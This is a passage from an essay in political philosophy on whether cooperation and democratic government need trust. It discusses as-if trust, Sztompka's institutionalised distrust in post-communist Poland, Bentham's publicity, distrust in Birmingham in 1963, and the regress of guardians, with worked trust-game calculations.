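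Lending is an easy case for the thesis, however, because a lender can write down the sum, the interest and the date of repayment, and everyone can see whether the money has arrived. Even here, impersonal institutions have not completely replaced personal ones. In the same volume, Bruce Carruthers describes how British and American lenders moved from judging borrowers by their reputation among acquaintances to judging them by standardised financial records. This let banks lend to strangers, but it excluded people without the right kind of record. Some people still borrow through rotating credit associations, whose members pay into a common pot and take turns to receive it.

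Cook and colleagues point out that an employer who monitors an employee can give her great responsibility without necessarily trusting her. A supermarket manager hands thousands of pounds to a cashier he hired last week because the till records every sale and somebody counts the cash. If she would gain 10 by stealing and lose 40 by being fired, he needs to check just over a quarter of her shifts to deter her. Monitoring works less well for senior managers, whose work is largely judgement, so companies often tie their pay to results. All this assumes that being watched doesn't make honest employees less honest, which experiments on penalties and monitoring have put in doubt.

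Patients are in a worse position than the supermarket manager, because most of them could watch an entire operation without knowing whether the surgeon was any good. Another surgeon could tell, which is the argument for professional self-regulation, in which doctors or lawyers set the entry exams, investigate complaints and expel colleagues who fall short. In terms of the game, self-regulation raises q by having people who understand the work look for misconduct. It can also lower q, because those people may be friends of the accused, and a scandal would embarrass the whole profession.

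State institutions support most of these arrangements. A contract is worth much less if no court will enforce it, and expelling a surgeon achieves little if he can keep operating without a licence. The state also protects people from robbery, and without that protection Ruth might not carry her money to the dealer. Cook and colleagues regard the state itself as a product of useful distrust, citing the American founders, whose suspicion of government led them to make officials accountable to voters.

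### Taking the risk anyway

People also cooperate when they have neither trust nor much protection. In *As-if trust*, MacKenzie and Moore (2024) imagine Albert, who lives in rainy northern England and has a leaking roof. The only roofers available have mixed online reviews and want thousands of pounds up front, promising a temporary repair now and the full job in two weeks. Albert doesn't trust them, but he pays. MacKenzie and Moore call this as-if trust, a conscious decision to act as if one trusted someone and to accept more risk than the evidence warrants.

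The trust game shows why this can be sensible. Ruth's threshold of two-thirds assumed that walking away costs nothing. Suppose Albert has the same gains and losses as Ruth, except that if he does nothing, the rain does damage worth 8. He should pay when

5p − 10(1 − p) > −8, or p > 2/15.

He should therefore hire the roofers even if he thinks there is only a 14% chance that they will come back and finish.

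MacKenzie and Moore use the idea to answer Warren's remark that a person unwilling to trust strangers not to mug him could not leave his house. They reply that he can leave without trusting anyone, because staying home forever would be worse than the risk. Cyclists similarly ride among drivers they have seen looking at their phones. People also take such risks out of affection. In another example, Miguel lends money to a brother who has a history of not repaying him, because he values their relationship more than the money.

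Faulkner (2018), in *Finding Trust in Government*, argues that society needs some basic trust to function. If distrust replaced it, nobody would hand over goods before payment or money before delivery, and people would have little reason to think that others wouldn't attack them. But a society could have less trust without having more distrust, just as Albert neither trusts nor distrusts the roofers. Faulkner also uses the word "trust" broadly. When he relies on someone to pay him because he knows they fear the consequences of not paying, he calls this predictive trust. Ruth's reliance on the dealer's fear of the court would qualify, so part of his disagreement with Cook and colleagues is about vocabulary.

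As-if trust shows that cooperation without trust is possible, but it doesn't make such cooperation look appealing. Albert hires people he has little reason to trust because water is coming through the ceiling. A society in which most deals were like this would be miserable to live in, even if everyone kept trading.

### Government without trust

Hardin made a stronger claim about citizens and officials. In his 2002 book, quoted by Faulkner, he concluded that trust in government is "conceptually and epistemologically impossible" for most citizens of large modern societies. It is conceptually impossible because encapsulated interest typically depends on a continuing relationship, and a member of the United States House of Representatives has no relationship with most of her around 760,000 constituents. It is epistemologically impossible because even if she had reasons to look after their interests,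 hardly any of them could know it.

In his lecture *Government without Trust*, Hardin (2011) makes the same point about theories that base trust on a person's character or moral commitments. A citizen might know one official or a small agency well enough to trust them, but not the government as a whole. He cites surveys suggesting that only about 5% of people know enough to judge much of the government trustworthy. Governments function anyway, so he considers the claim that they need citizens' trust to function at all "prima facie false." If he is right, good government must depend on something other than trust, such as the checks that Madison favoured.

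This argument shows that governments can function without *well-founded* trust from most citizens, but not that they can function without trust. The other 95% might trust officials on very little evidence, much as airline passengers trust a pilot they have never seen, and the government might depend on that trust. To rule this out, Hardin would need cases of governments that function well although most citizens have no trust in them, well-founded or not.

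Hardin (2013) argues in *Government without trust* that falling trust may not be a symptom of a major problem. He suggests that governments have less control over economic life in a globalised economy, so people have less need to trust them. This is his least convincing argument. In 2020, governments around the world closed schools, shops and borders within weeks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people no longer have much reason to care who governs them.

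In *Trust without knowledge?*, a reply to Hardin, Möllering (2013) concedes that trust in government may be overrated but finds it "overstated" to call it impossible or unnecessary. He objects that Hardin considers only trust based on a judgement of someone's trustworthiness. Simmel described a kind of trust that goes further than the evidence, and Hardin's argument about what citizens can know does not apply to it. Möllering also denies that confidence and distrust are simple alternatives to trust, and suggests that some of Hardin's assumptions are about trust in a whole system, which researchers could study directly.

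A more direct answer is that trusting an official need not involve any belief about her interests. In *Political Trust, Commitment and Responsiveness*, Festenstein (2020) argues that to trust someone to do something is to attribute a commitment to her and rely on her to meet it. In his example, he can trust a tennis opponent to play fairly even if she wants to humiliate him. Similarly, Ruth can trust a tax inspector to apply the rules because he took a job that commits him to doing so, even if she doesn't think he cares about her. Faulkner similarly argues that we often trust people to do something because we think they *ought* to do it, and we presume that they will unless we have reason to think otherwise.

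This is enough to reject the claim that citizens cannot trust officials, because ordinary citizens know roughly what a judge or a tax inspector has undertaken to do, even if they know nothing about the person. But it doesn't follow that citizens have to trust officials.

Budnik (2018), in *Trust, reliance, and democracy*, argues that citizens need to be able to rely on their representatives in particular respects, but don't need to trust them. He thinks laws and institutions can provide this reliability. If a minister has to publish her meetings with lobbyists, for example, voters can find out whom she has met without judging her character. Budnik claims that, on this view, citizens no longer have to reconcile trusting their representatives with monitoring them, and can respond more flexibly to unforeseen circumstances. He also claims that it makes it harder for populists to make public debate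 about loyalty and betrayal.

Budnik seems right that citizens should spend more effort on rules than on judging politicians' sincerity. But reliance can be as dangerous as trust when the safeguards are weak. Festenstein mentions the German conservatives who relied on Hitler because they thought they could manage him in power and that his rule would serve their interests. This was a catastrophic mistake even if they didn't trust him. Budnik's argument is also about officials, so it leaves open whether citizens need to trust each other. *Political Trust in the New Age of Autocratization* (2026) argues that democracy requires citizens to assume that their fellow citizens are committed to it.

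### What no contract covers

Unforeseen circumstances are a problem for any system of enforcement, because nobody has written a rule for them. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what each side must do in every possible situation. Nearly all contracts are incomplete. Ruth's warranty might cover a broken gearbox but not a smell of fish that appears only in hot weather.

In the trust game, this affects q, which is the product of three probabilities. A rule must cover the misconduct, somebody must notice it, and somebody must be able to prove it. If each of these happens half the time (given that the earlier ones have), q is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the penalty has to be more than 80. If no rule covers the misconduct, q is zero and no penalty is large enough.

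Larger penalties are also risky, because courts make mistakes. Suppose the court catches 12.5% of cheats but also wrongly punishes 5% of honest sellers. If the penalty is F, an honest seller expects to make 5 − 0.05F per sale and a cheat expects 15 − 0.125F, so honesty pays better only if 0.075F > 10, or F > 133. But with a penalty that large, honest sellers and cheats would both lose at least 1.7 on an average sale, and would do better to close their businesses. Very large penalties for misconduct that is hard to prove can therefore destroy the cooperation they were supposed to protect.

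The economist Kenneth Arrow discussed this kind of problem in medicine in 1963. Patients can't try out an operation before buying it, and they usually know much less than the surgeon about whether they need it, so they expect doctors to put their welfare before profit. In *The Limits of Organization* (1974), Arrow called trust a lubricant of social life that saves people a lot of trouble, and said it is hard to buy because anyone who has to buy it already has doubts about it. The introduction to *Whom Can We Trust?* questions whether trust does for markets and governments what Arrow thought it did for organisations. The French credit markets are good evidence for that doubt about lending, but a borrower who has promised to repay 500 francs in March has far less discretion than a surgeon performing an operation.

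Laws can remove some of the discretion in medicine. Irena Stepanikova and colleagues, in the same volume, interviewed American patients and doctors about what builds or damages trust between them. One thing that damaged it was the perception that doctors ordered tests from laboratories in which they had a financial interest. A law could forbid doctors to own such laboratories, but it couldn't specify how long a doctor should keep thinking about a puzzling symptom after the patient has left. The study also found that some doctors built trust by siding with their patients against insurance companies, which suggests that patients cared about a doctor's loyalty as well as her competence.

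Child care is harder still to arrange without trust. Faulkner mentions parents leaving a child with day-care staff for the first time, when the staff are still strangers. An inspector can count the staff, check for criminal records and test the lock on the gate, but he can't be there every time a two-year-old cries, and the child can't report what happened. Whether she is comforted or left in a corner depends almost entirely on the carer.

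The child needs a trustworthy carer, though, whether or not the parent trusts that carer. A mother who can't afford to lose her job may leave her daughter at a nursery she has doubts about and worry all day. This is as-if trust again, and if the carer happens to be kind, the child will be fine. Incomplete contracts therefore show that some valuable cooperation needs people with good motives, which safeguards can't fully replace. They are weaker evidence that the other side has to trust those people. Without trust, however, some parents who would have preferred to work will stay at home, and others will go to work anxious.

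Cook and colleagues could reply that reputation and the wish to keep a job still restrain people in situations their contracts don't cover. This is a good reply when people eventually discover the misconduct. A restaurant can't promise in writing that the soup will be delicious, but customers soon find out and stop coming. The reply is much weaker when a doctor hurries, because the patient may never learn that the doctor would have found the disease with another five minutes.

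James Walker and Elinor Ostrom, also in *Whom Can We Trust?*, draw a stronger conclusion from laboratory and field experiments on cooperation. They argue that cooperation lasts only if it is built on trust and reciprocity, and that people often have to rely on these norms even in single encounters, where nobody has a later chance to return a favour. They don't think norms are enough, and they want institutions that help people find out who is trustworthy. Such experiments are most informative about situations like the nursery, where no judge can settle the matter afterwards, and less informative about whether two strangers need to trust each other when a court can easily see who broke the contract.

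The thesis of Cook, Hardin and Levi holds up best where people can describe good performance in advance, see whether it happened and compensate the victim if it did not. Loans, parcels, standard goods and the cashier's till fit this description, and they make up a large share of dealings between strangers. Medicine and child care partly fit it. Safeguards can ensure that the surgeon has a licence and that the nursery has enough staff, but they leave the quality of attention to the people who do the work.

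This account doesn't fit friendship at all. Suppose Ruth is in hospital and Tom visits her every day because a contract would make him pay £500 for each visit he missed. The contract works, but Ruth would be hurt to learn about it, because she wanted him to come for her sake. Woodruff contrasts Cook and colleagues with Michael Taylor, who objects that treating every reasoned decision as a weighing of material incentives ignores personal and moral commitments. His objection seems misplaced for warranties and bank loans, since hardly anyone minds why a bank's customers repay it, but it applies to Tom's visits, because Ruth mostly values the commitment behind them.

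## If distrust is built into institutions, should citizens trust them?

Cook, Hardin and Levi treat reliable institutions mainly as a substitute for trust. The Polish sociologist Piotr Sztompka thinks institutions designed around distrust also make people more trusting. If he is right, Ruth has more reason to trust a minister when she knows that the people who wrote the constitution expected dishonest officials.

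### Sztompka's two paradoxes

*Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy* (Sztompka, 1997) argues that how much people trust depends on three things: their estimate of how trustworthy the other side is, the basic trustfulness they acquired while growing up, and whether they live in a "culture of trust" or distrust. The culture is a norm, so a customer who counts her change twice in front of the cashier gets odd looks where trust is normal, but would look like a fool for not counting it where distrust is. Sztompka thinks the culture is the easiest of the three for politics to influence, and that the best way to do so is to design democratic institutions and keep them working.

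His first paradox is that democracy creates a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust. Courts, elections and audits make rules more certain, government more open and stable, and officials more accountable, so people who trust are disappointed less often and lose less when they are. In the earlier calculation for office-holders, limiting the loss lowered the chance of honesty needed for trust from 0.99 to 0.8. Someone who thinks nine officials in ten are honest would therefore trust them only with the safeguards in place, although her opinion of officials is the same either way.

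The second paradox is that safeguards increase trust most when people seldom have to use them. Sztompka wants them to remain a "potential insurance of trustworthiness", used only after significant breaches. If parliament impeached a minister every month, voters might admire the procedure but would be unlikely to trust ministers.

Sztompka's definition of trust gives another reason for restraint. In *Mistrusting Civility*, he calls trust a bet on what other people will freely do, and remarks that it would be odd to trust a convict to remain in prison. Similarly, if auditors followed a minister everywhere, citizens could rely on her, but they would not be betting on her free choices. So safeguards can produce trust in his sense only if they leave officials some freedom to misbehave.

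Baier would object that even loose safeguards produce only reliance, since officials may be behaving well because they fear the auditor. The best reply is probably that safeguards also affect who wants the job. Suppose that 50 of 100 candidates for office want bribes. If audits make bribes hard to collect and 40 of those 50 choose other careers, the share of honest candidates rises from 50% to 83% (50 out of 60). Citizens then have better grounds for trusting officials' motives, even though nobody's character has improved. How often this happens is an empirical question, and a corrupt candidate might also stay in politics and learn to hide the bribes.

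### Twelve kinds of insurance

Sztompka identifies at least twelve principles of democratic government that have distrust built into them. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* later condensed these into six for people who supervise AI systems. The principles guard against abuse of power. Suppose, for example, that the mayor of Ruth's town wants to demolish her street and sell the land to his brother-in-law, who plans to build a stadium.

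Under the principle of legitimacy, Ruth can ask what gives the mayor any power over her street. This principle reflects the suspicion that people will give orders they have no right to give. Periodic elections and fixed terms guard against rulers who would never leave voluntarily. They may come too late for her street, but they limit how many streets one bad mayor can demolish. Collective decisions guard against one person's folly or greed. If a majority of a 21-member council must approve the sale, the brother-in-law has to persuade eleven people. Divided powers and limits on each institution's authority reflect the suspicion that every institution will try to expand, so the council cannot hear Ruth's appeal against its own decision.

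The rule of law and independent courts guard against officials who make exceptions for themselves. If the mayor needs planning permission like everyone else, a judge can stop the bulldozers until he gets it. He might then ask his friends in parliament to abolish planning permission for stadiums and compensation for the people who lose their homes. Constitutionalism and judicial review reflect the suspicion that legislators will rewrite rules that get in their way, and they allow a court to strike down such a law. Litigation means that Ruth can sue the council herself. Her right to go to court would be worth much less if she had to wait for a public prosecutor who is friends with the mayor to bring the case.

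Judges are distrusted too, so due process gives Ruth notice of the hearing, a chance to answer the council's evidence and a right to appeal. Civic rights protect her if she organises a march, and open communication protects the newspaper that prints the brother-in-law's name, which the mayor wants to keep secret. Universalism, the requirement to treat everyone by the same standards, stops the mayor paying his supporters double for their houses. Law enforcement partly guards against citizens, including the contractor who ignores the judge's order and the neighbour who sets fire to the contractor's van.

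These safeguards protect people in different ways. Ruth would much prefer a court order, which prevents the loss, to damages, which compensate for it afterwards, or an election, which only stops it happening again.

Some of the twelve features fit Sztompka's theory only loosely. Many people want majority decisions because they think everyone should have an equal say, and they would want them even if they trusted the mayor completely. If trust grows in a country that has all twelve, it may be growing mostly because people feel respected, rather than because the institutions were designed around distrust.

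### When nothing happens

Sztompka's second paradox also has a practical difficulty. A safeguard may go unused because officials behave well, or because nobody is looking.

Suppose Ruth thought the council equally likely to be honest or corrupt, and the town's auditor then found no fraud for five years. If the auditor had a 50% chance each year of catching a corrupt council, such a council had only about a 3% chance of escaping all five times (0.5⁵), so Ruth can now be about 97% sure that the council is honest. If the auditor barely opened the books and had a 2% chance each year, the reports would look the same, but a corrupt council would have escaped about 90% of the time (0.98⁵), and Ruth should be only about 53% sure.

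The paradox is therefore much more convincing about punishment than about inspection. Rare impeachments are a good sign, provided that somebody could have discovered grounds for one. But audits should be frequent, and elections have to take place even when everyone is happy with the government.

### Poland after communism

Sztompka's own case is Poland in the early 1990s. Poles could vote in free elections and had registered more than 100 political parties, about 20 of which won seats in the first democratically elected parliament. Yet in the polls he collected, 87% thought politicians cared only about their own interests and careers, 79% thought court verdicts depended on social status, and 60% believed that official figures for inflation or growth were false.

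He also looked at what people did. About 29% were seriously considering emigration. Savers held around 36% of their savings in foreign currency. Trade in hardened doors, gas pistols and guard dogs flourished. People gave generously to a telethon for sick children, and the same people, he wrote, "will use all their wits to evade taxes."

History explains some of this distrust. Foreign powers ruled a partitioned Poland until 1918, Germany occupied it from 1939, and the Soviet Union dominated it from 1945, so Poles had learned to see the state as somebody else's. Distrust also reinforced itself, because where most people cheat, anyone who trusts them loses money and gets called naive. People looked for substitutes for trust, such as bribes, connections or the dream of a strong leader who would restore order. Sztompka's *Worrying about Trust* (2007) suggests that distrust can lead to corruption,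 because people who don't expect fair treatment buy favourable treatment, and that this corruption can then create more distrust when others find out.

Sztompka saw little use in telling Poles to trust more, since they distrusted the people who would be telling them. He recommended consistent reforms, a constitution that is hard to amend, secure rights and laws that apply to everyone. He particularly wanted politicians to stop treating reform as an experiment, because people won't plan beyond next year if they think the rules may change by then.

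The Polish evidence shows that people can go on distrusting democratic institutions for years after acquiring them. Sztompka didn't expect safeguards to create trust quickly, so this isn't a problem for his view. He cited Ralf Dahrendorf's estimate that a country can change its laws in months and its economy in years, but that its citizens' habits may take decades to change.

It is much weaker evidence that safeguards eventually create trust. By the time his chapter appeared, Sztompka had added a footnote reporting clear signs that trust was recovering, but Poland's economy was recovering too, and he had no similar country without the safeguards for comparison. Sztompka (2008) later found some truth in both the gloomy and the hopeful accounts of the transition. Several of his indicators also measure more than distrust. After the inflation of 1989 and 1990, saving in dollars was prudent whatever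 one thought of the government, and a doctor might emigrate because a German hospital paid better. He counted strikes and marches as signs of distrust, although Poles who distrusted a police state even more might have been too frightened to march.

Sztompka himself was puzzled that by 2007 trust in rulers seemed to be falling in both old and new democracies, while democracy was spreading. If democratic safeguards breed trust, the old democracies should have had plenty of it. He suggested that trust was falling because globalisation makes power harder to see and to hold to account. That may be true, but his explanation looks ad hoc, which was his own complaint about the existing ones.

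Poland raises a different problem, because distrust of its Constitutional Tribunal first helped politicians to capture this safeguard and then became the sensible response to the captured court. After 2015 the newly elected governing party encouraged distrust of the Tribunal while filling it with allies, and then used what remained of the court's prestige to make party policies look constitutional. Piotrowski, in *A Republic of distrust, fear and division*, argues that a narrative of distrust had brought Poland's rulers to power, and that they kept it going with frightening stories about refugees, terrorism and foreign ways of life. In 2020 the reorganised Tribunal ruled out abortion on the ground of severe foetal abnormality. Huge protests followed, and trust in the Tribunal fell rapidly.

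### Bentham's watchful public

A citizen who thinks the inflation figures are false needs some way to check them. Jeremy Bentham made this kind of checking central to his theory of government. In *Political Tactics*, an essay on parliamentary procedure written around the time of the French Revolution, he argued that assemblies should admit spectators and publish their debates and votes. He considered the objection that this would be a system of distrust, and readily agreed that it was. He thought people with great power and great temptations to abuse it were exactly the people to distrust.

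Jonathan Bruno's *Vigilance and Confidence* (2017) reconstructs how Bentham expected this suspicion to end in trust. Suspicious citizens watch their representatives. The representatives behave better because they expect citizens to expose any misconduct. Since the proceedings are public, citizens can see the improvement, and their confidence is justified.

This last step is why honest rulers should want publicity too. Bentham wrote that "suspicion always attaches to mystery." An assembly that met in secret might do excellent work, but voters could not tell it from a corrupt one.

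The mechanism seems to undermine itself, though. Confident citizens have less reason to watch, and officials whom nobody watches have less reason to behave. A small model shows how serious this is. Suppose an official gains 10 from an abuse and loses 40 if somebody exposes it. As with the dishonest dealer, the chance of exposure has to be above 1/4 to deter him. Now suppose it costs Ruth 1 to spend an evening checking the council's accounts, which is enough to expose any abuse, and that exposing one saves her 20. If x is the probability of an abuse, checking is worth her while when

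20x > 1, or x > 1/20.

If officials never cheat, Ruth gains nothing by spending her evenings checking on them, so she will stop. If she stops altogether, they will cheat, and she will have good reason to start again. The only rates at which neither side can gain by changing its behaviour are 5% for cheating and 25% for checking. So the mechanism doesn't collapse when citizens become less vigilant, but it doesn't eliminate abuse.

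Doubling the penalty to 80 does not change the amount of cheating in this model. Ruth can now deter officials by checking 12.5% of the time, so she checks half as often, and they still cheat 5% of the time. But if the council has to publish its accounts in a form that Ruth can search in a few minutes, and the cost of checking falls from 1 to 0.2, the rate of cheating falls to 1%. This supports Bentham's interest in publicity, since it suggests that open accounts can reduce cheating when harsher punishments cannot.

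A real town has thousands of people like Ruth, each of whom would prefer somebody else to read the accounts. Bentham expected only some people to watch. He divided the public into a large group who pay little attention to politics, a group who borrow their opinions from others, and a smaller group who inform themselves and make up their own minds. Most people can therefore pay less attention as long as the last group keeps watching. Some of its members will do so even when the voters are content, because an opposition councillor wants the mayor's job and a reporter wants a front-page story.

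Institutionalised distrust fails when the people who scrutinise officials disappear. If the only local newspaper closes and one party holds every council seat, the council can hold all its meetings in public and still do what it likes. Officials may behave well for a while out of habit or because they haven't realised that nobody is watching. During that time, citizens will see no sign that the basis for their confidence has gone.

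People can watch officials without thinking badly of them. Ruth can check the accounts out of mistrust without assuming that the treasurer is a thief.

### When citizens distrust their institutions

Bertsou, in *Rethinking political distrust* (2019), argues that building distrust into institutions does not make distrustful citizens good for democracy, because a reason for designing safeguards is different from an attitude towards the institutions that have them. On her account, citizens who distrust a government judge it to be incompetent, unethical or opposed to their interests. Hume, Madison and Bentham gave good reasons for having courts and checks on power, but established democracies already have these, and she thinks they then need political trust. Widespread distrust in such a country means that people think badly of their politicians and the results they produce or, worse, think the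 safeguards have failed.

Others had argued that people who mistakenly distrust someone lose only the benefits of the cooperation that didn't happen. Bertsou replies that mistaken distrust does much more harm in politics. Someone who distrusts an honest car dealer can go to another dealer, but few people can easily move to another state. If voters distrust one government after another, they will eventually lose faith in elections, because changing the government no longer seems to help. Governments that people distrust also find it hard to carry out their policies, even good ones.

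The threshold formula can include this. It previously counted not trusting an official as zero. Suppose that distrusting an honest official instead costs D, because people ignore a competent health ministry's advice in an epidemic, for example. Trusting is then better on average when

p × G − (1 − p) × L > −p × D, or p > L / (G + D + L).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 4, the threshold for trust was 0.8. If D is 5, it falls to 0.4. Withholding trust may therefore be unwise when it makes government unworkable, even for people who would be right to withhold it if doing so did no harm.

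The criminologist John Braithwaite similarly recommends putting distrust into institutions and trust into the culture. Bertsou's distinction is also compatible with the view of Sztompka, who wanted distrust built into the rules so that people could have less of it in their lives.

But her argument doesn't fully support her conclusion that government needs trust. She insists that a lack of trust differs from distrust. A man who has never formed an opinion of the tax office and pays his taxes on time does the government no harm. The damage she describes comes from people who distrust, so it gives governments a reason to avoid earning distrust, but it doesn't show that they need everyone else's trust.

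Some evidence suggests that democracies can manage with little public confidence in their institutions. Dogan (2001), in *Trust-mistrust in European Democracies*, found that many Europeans had no confidence in parliaments, parties, courts or the police, but did not challenge the legitimacy of democracy because they could not imagine a realistic alternative. This is a rather fragile basis for a political system, since people might stop accepting democracy as soon as somebody offers an alternative they find realistic.

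Bertsou's argument also treats safeguards as something a country either has or lacks. Bentham argues that publicity works only if people keep looking. The two views are compatible if mistrustful people will do this, but not if only distrustful people, who expect to find corruption, will bother to read the accounts.

### Distrust in Birmingham

Bertsou admits that her view is hardest to defend when people have good reason for distrust. She thinks the most convincing case for distrust concerns marginalised groups living under unjust laws. Meena Krishnamurthy makes that case in *(White) Tyranny and the Democratic Value of Distrust* (2015), drawing on Martin Luther King's *Why We Can't Wait*. She defines distrust as the confident belief that other people or institutions will not act as justice requires. This is narrower than the usual definition, which also includes the expectation that they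 will be incompetent.

In September 1962, merchants in Birmingham, Alabama, promised Black leaders to take down the segregation signs in their shops, and the leaders agreed to hold off demonstrations. The merchants took down a few signs but later put them back, and left the rest up. Martin Luther King Jr. and his colleagues concluded that the city's white leaders would not give up segregation unless forced to, and in the spring of 1963 they organised sit-ins, marches and a boycott. White clergymen who called themselves sympathetic urged them to be patient, but King wrote that "Wait" had almost always meant "Never".

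If King had trusted the merchants again, he would probably have waited for another promise. Krishnamurthy argues that distrust of this kind can protect democracy from tyranny. A majority that denies a minority its rights is tyrannical even if it wins elections. People who are confident that the majority won't act justly on its own have a reason to resist it, and non-violent resistance can force it to change. By May, Birmingham's businesses had agreed to desegregate their lunch counters, and the following year Congress passed the Civil Rights Act.

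Most of this is compatible with Bertsou's view. She accepts that when safeguards fail, the first task is to repair them, and they had plainly failed in Alabama, where officials kept most Black adults from voting. King's distrust was also selective. He expected no justice from Birmingham's police commissioner, but he appealed to the Constitution, openly broke a court order and went to jail for it, hoping the rest of the country would respond.

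The marchers were moved by trust as well as distrust. Plenty of Poles distrusted their government, and many of them stayed at home on election day. Sztompka observes that protesters must have some trust in their movement and its chances of success. In Birmingham, the marchers had to count on each other not to hit back when the police set dogs on them, so someone who distrusted everyone equally would probably not have gone.

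Generalising from one group is also risky. Bertsou cites research finding that minorities in established democracies routinely have more political trust than majorities, though African Americans are an exception. Some people with good reason to distrust may therefore not do so, and Krishnamurthy's mechanism will not protect them.

### Who pays for distrust?

Jason D'Cruz worries more about people who are distrusted. In *Humble Trust* (2019), he challenges the common view that trusting is risky while distrusting is safe. Distrust also carries risks, but they often fall on the person distrusted, who may have done nothing to deserve it.

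For example, suppose 100 teenagers from the east side of town and 100 from the west visit a shop each week, and two from each side steal something. The shop's guard distrusts the east side, so he follows only those teenagers. He catches both thieves from the east and neither from the west. His records now show thieves only from the east, so he feels he was right. He has also followed 98 honest teenagers around the shop. If he had to suffer the humiliation himself, he might have looked for a better method. He leaves D out of the formula because it falls on them.

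In this example the guard is wrong, but his evidence seems to prove him right. Distrust can also lead people to act in ways that justify it. A teenager whom every shopkeeper already treats as a thief has much less to lose by stealing than one with a good name, and may resent the shopkeepers enough to take a chocolate bar. People who are refused jobs because employers distrust them may also have fewer chances to show that they are honest.

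For D'Cruz, humble trust involves doubting whether one's own feelings of trust and distrust are reliable, and being willing to give people a chance when those feelings may be mistaken. It doesn't require trusting everybody. The guard might reasonably keep watching his shop, but he should question why he is so sure about the east side.

This fits rather well with institutionalised distrust. If the shop checks every tenth customer's bag, it can catch thieves without deciding in advance who looks like one. Sztompka's principle of universalism requires the same of the state. The fit is poorer when a rule that applies to everyone on paper is enforced mostly against one neighbourhood, because the institution, like the guard, is then deciding in advance whom to suspect, but on a larger scale.

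D'Cruz's humility about distrust is harder to reconcile with Krishnamurthy's argument, which depends on confident distrust. Some white southerners did support the civil rights movement, and King named several of them in his letter from Birmingham's jail. A marcher who distrusted every white person in the city would have been unfair to such supporters. But the sheriff has far more power than the marcher. His mistaken distrust can put an innocent man in a cell, while the marcher's hurts a sympathetic person's feelings and may lose the movement an ally. Humility is therefore more urgent for the sheriff, though it isn't pointless for the marcher. Justified distrust of an institution can also harm the people who feel it, as when patients mistreated by doctors avoid another doctor who would have helped them.

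Bertsou and Krishnamurthy disagree more about who should judge whether the safeguards are working. Bertsou writes about established democracies with working constitutions, and says that distrust there should alarm anyone interested in democratic stability. In 1963 most white Americans would have said that the United States was such a country. It had competitive elections, independent courts and a free press. The people these safeguards failed were much better placed to notice, and a poll of the whole population would mostly have recorded everyone else's views. In 1964 about three-quarters of Americans told pollsters that they trusted the government in Washington to do what is right at least most of the time, while most Black adults in Alabama were still not registered to vote.

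## Do the safeguards themselves depend on trust?

Alabama's safeguards failed its Black citizens because the registrars, sheriffs and jurors who operated them did not want them to work. Every safeguard depends in this way on the people who operate it. A judge can restrain a minister, but something then has to restrain the judge, and a higher judge would need restraining too. Anyone who wants to replace trust with safeguards has to explain where this chain of restraints ends.

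### Who restrains the judge?

Suppose a minister will take bribes unless a guardian stops him, and the guardian will take a share unless a second guardian stops her. Nobody restrains the last guardian in the chain. If everyone is a knave, she neglects her duty, so the guardian below her has nothing to fear and neglects his, and so on down to the minister, who takes bribes no matter how many guardians there are.

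Now let h be the chance that a guardian does her job even when nobody makes her. One such guardian anywhere in the chain is enough, because she makes the person below her do his job, and he does the same to the next. With n independent guardians, the chance that somebody restrains the minister is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ.

If h is 0.3, this is 30% with one guardian, 83% with five and 97% with ten. If h is zero, it is zero with any number of guardians. So extra layers can turn a little trustworthiness into a lot of protection, but only if there is some to start with. The formula can overstate this protection, because one party may appoint all ten guardians. And if Locke was right about temptation, h is lowest at the top of the chain, where people have the most power.

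Guardians can also watch each other in a circle. The judge can convict the minister, parliament can impeach the judge, voters can dismiss parliament, and the judge protects the voters' right to vote, so in principle everyone is watched. With the same gain of 10 and loss of 40 as the official whose accounts Ruth could check, a guardian will do her duty if she thinks there is more than a 1/4 chance that the guardian watching her is doing his. Under the same written rules, the guardians may therefore all work or all be idle, depending on which they expect of each other, and either expectation turns out to be correct.

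The circle, unlike the chain, can therefore work among knaves, who only have to rely on each other's fear. But it depends on expectations that the rules cannot guarantee. A rumour that parliament will no longer impeach anybody could make judges careless. A party that controls several guardians at once can also break the circle, as it can break Madison's separation of powers.

The remaining possibility is that the regress stops at something that restrains people without anyone having the job of enforcing it, perhaps conscience, a shared norm or the wish for a good reputation. People can think badly of a corrupt judge without anyone paying them to or checking that they do.

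### Detectives in the forest

In Tokugawa-era Japan, villagers took firewood and building materials from shared forests. Every household gained by taking more than its share, and it was hard to watch them all. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *New Study Reveals the Social Leverage Effect* describes how villages appointed detectives to monitor the forest and penalise rule-breakers. A detective could have taken bribes, or fined people he disliked. But it is much easier to watch a few detectives than everyone in the woods, and a corrupt detective could lose his job and his standing in the village.

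Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, in *The social leverage effect* (2024), built a mathematical model of this solution. In the model, people called actors play many rounds. In some rounds an actor meets a stranger, who decides whether to trust him. If she does, he gains, and he can then either keep faith with her, which leaves him with less, or cheat. In other rounds he can contribute to an institution that polices such meetings, or leave this to others. His only gain from contributing is a better reputation. Strangers sometimes learn what an actor did in the previous round. They trust those who kept faith or contributed, and avoid those who did not.

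The authors' own settings show how this works, if we suppose that keeping faith costs 0.4. Being trusted is worth 2. There is a 1/4 chance that anyone observes an actor keeping faith, and a 1/2 chance that he meets a stranger in the next round and can use his good name. Keeping faith therefore earns him

2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.25

in the next round. Even someone who cares about the future as much as the present won't pay 0.4 for this. Reputation alone fails, and strangers who understand this trust nobody.

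Supporting the institution costs only a third as much, about 0.13, and others observe it three times as often, so it earns

2 × 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.75.

Anyone who values the next round about a fifth as much as the present one will contribute. Suppose nine actors in ten contribute, and the institution turns each unit they give into three units of incentives. It then has 0.36 units to spend on each meeting with a stranger. If it splits this equally between fines and monitoring, it can fine cheats 0.18 units and raise the chance of others learning how an actor behaved, from 25% to 70%.

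The original problem is now much easier. An actor who keeps faith gets 0.22 less than one who cheats, but earns a good reputation worth about 0.64. Actors will therefore keep faith if they value the next round at least about 35% as much as this one, whereas before no amount of patience was enough. (These figures slightly simplify the model, which also lets strangers trust people without a record.) Lie-Panis and his colleagues compare the institution to a pulley, which lets a weak person lift a heavy load.

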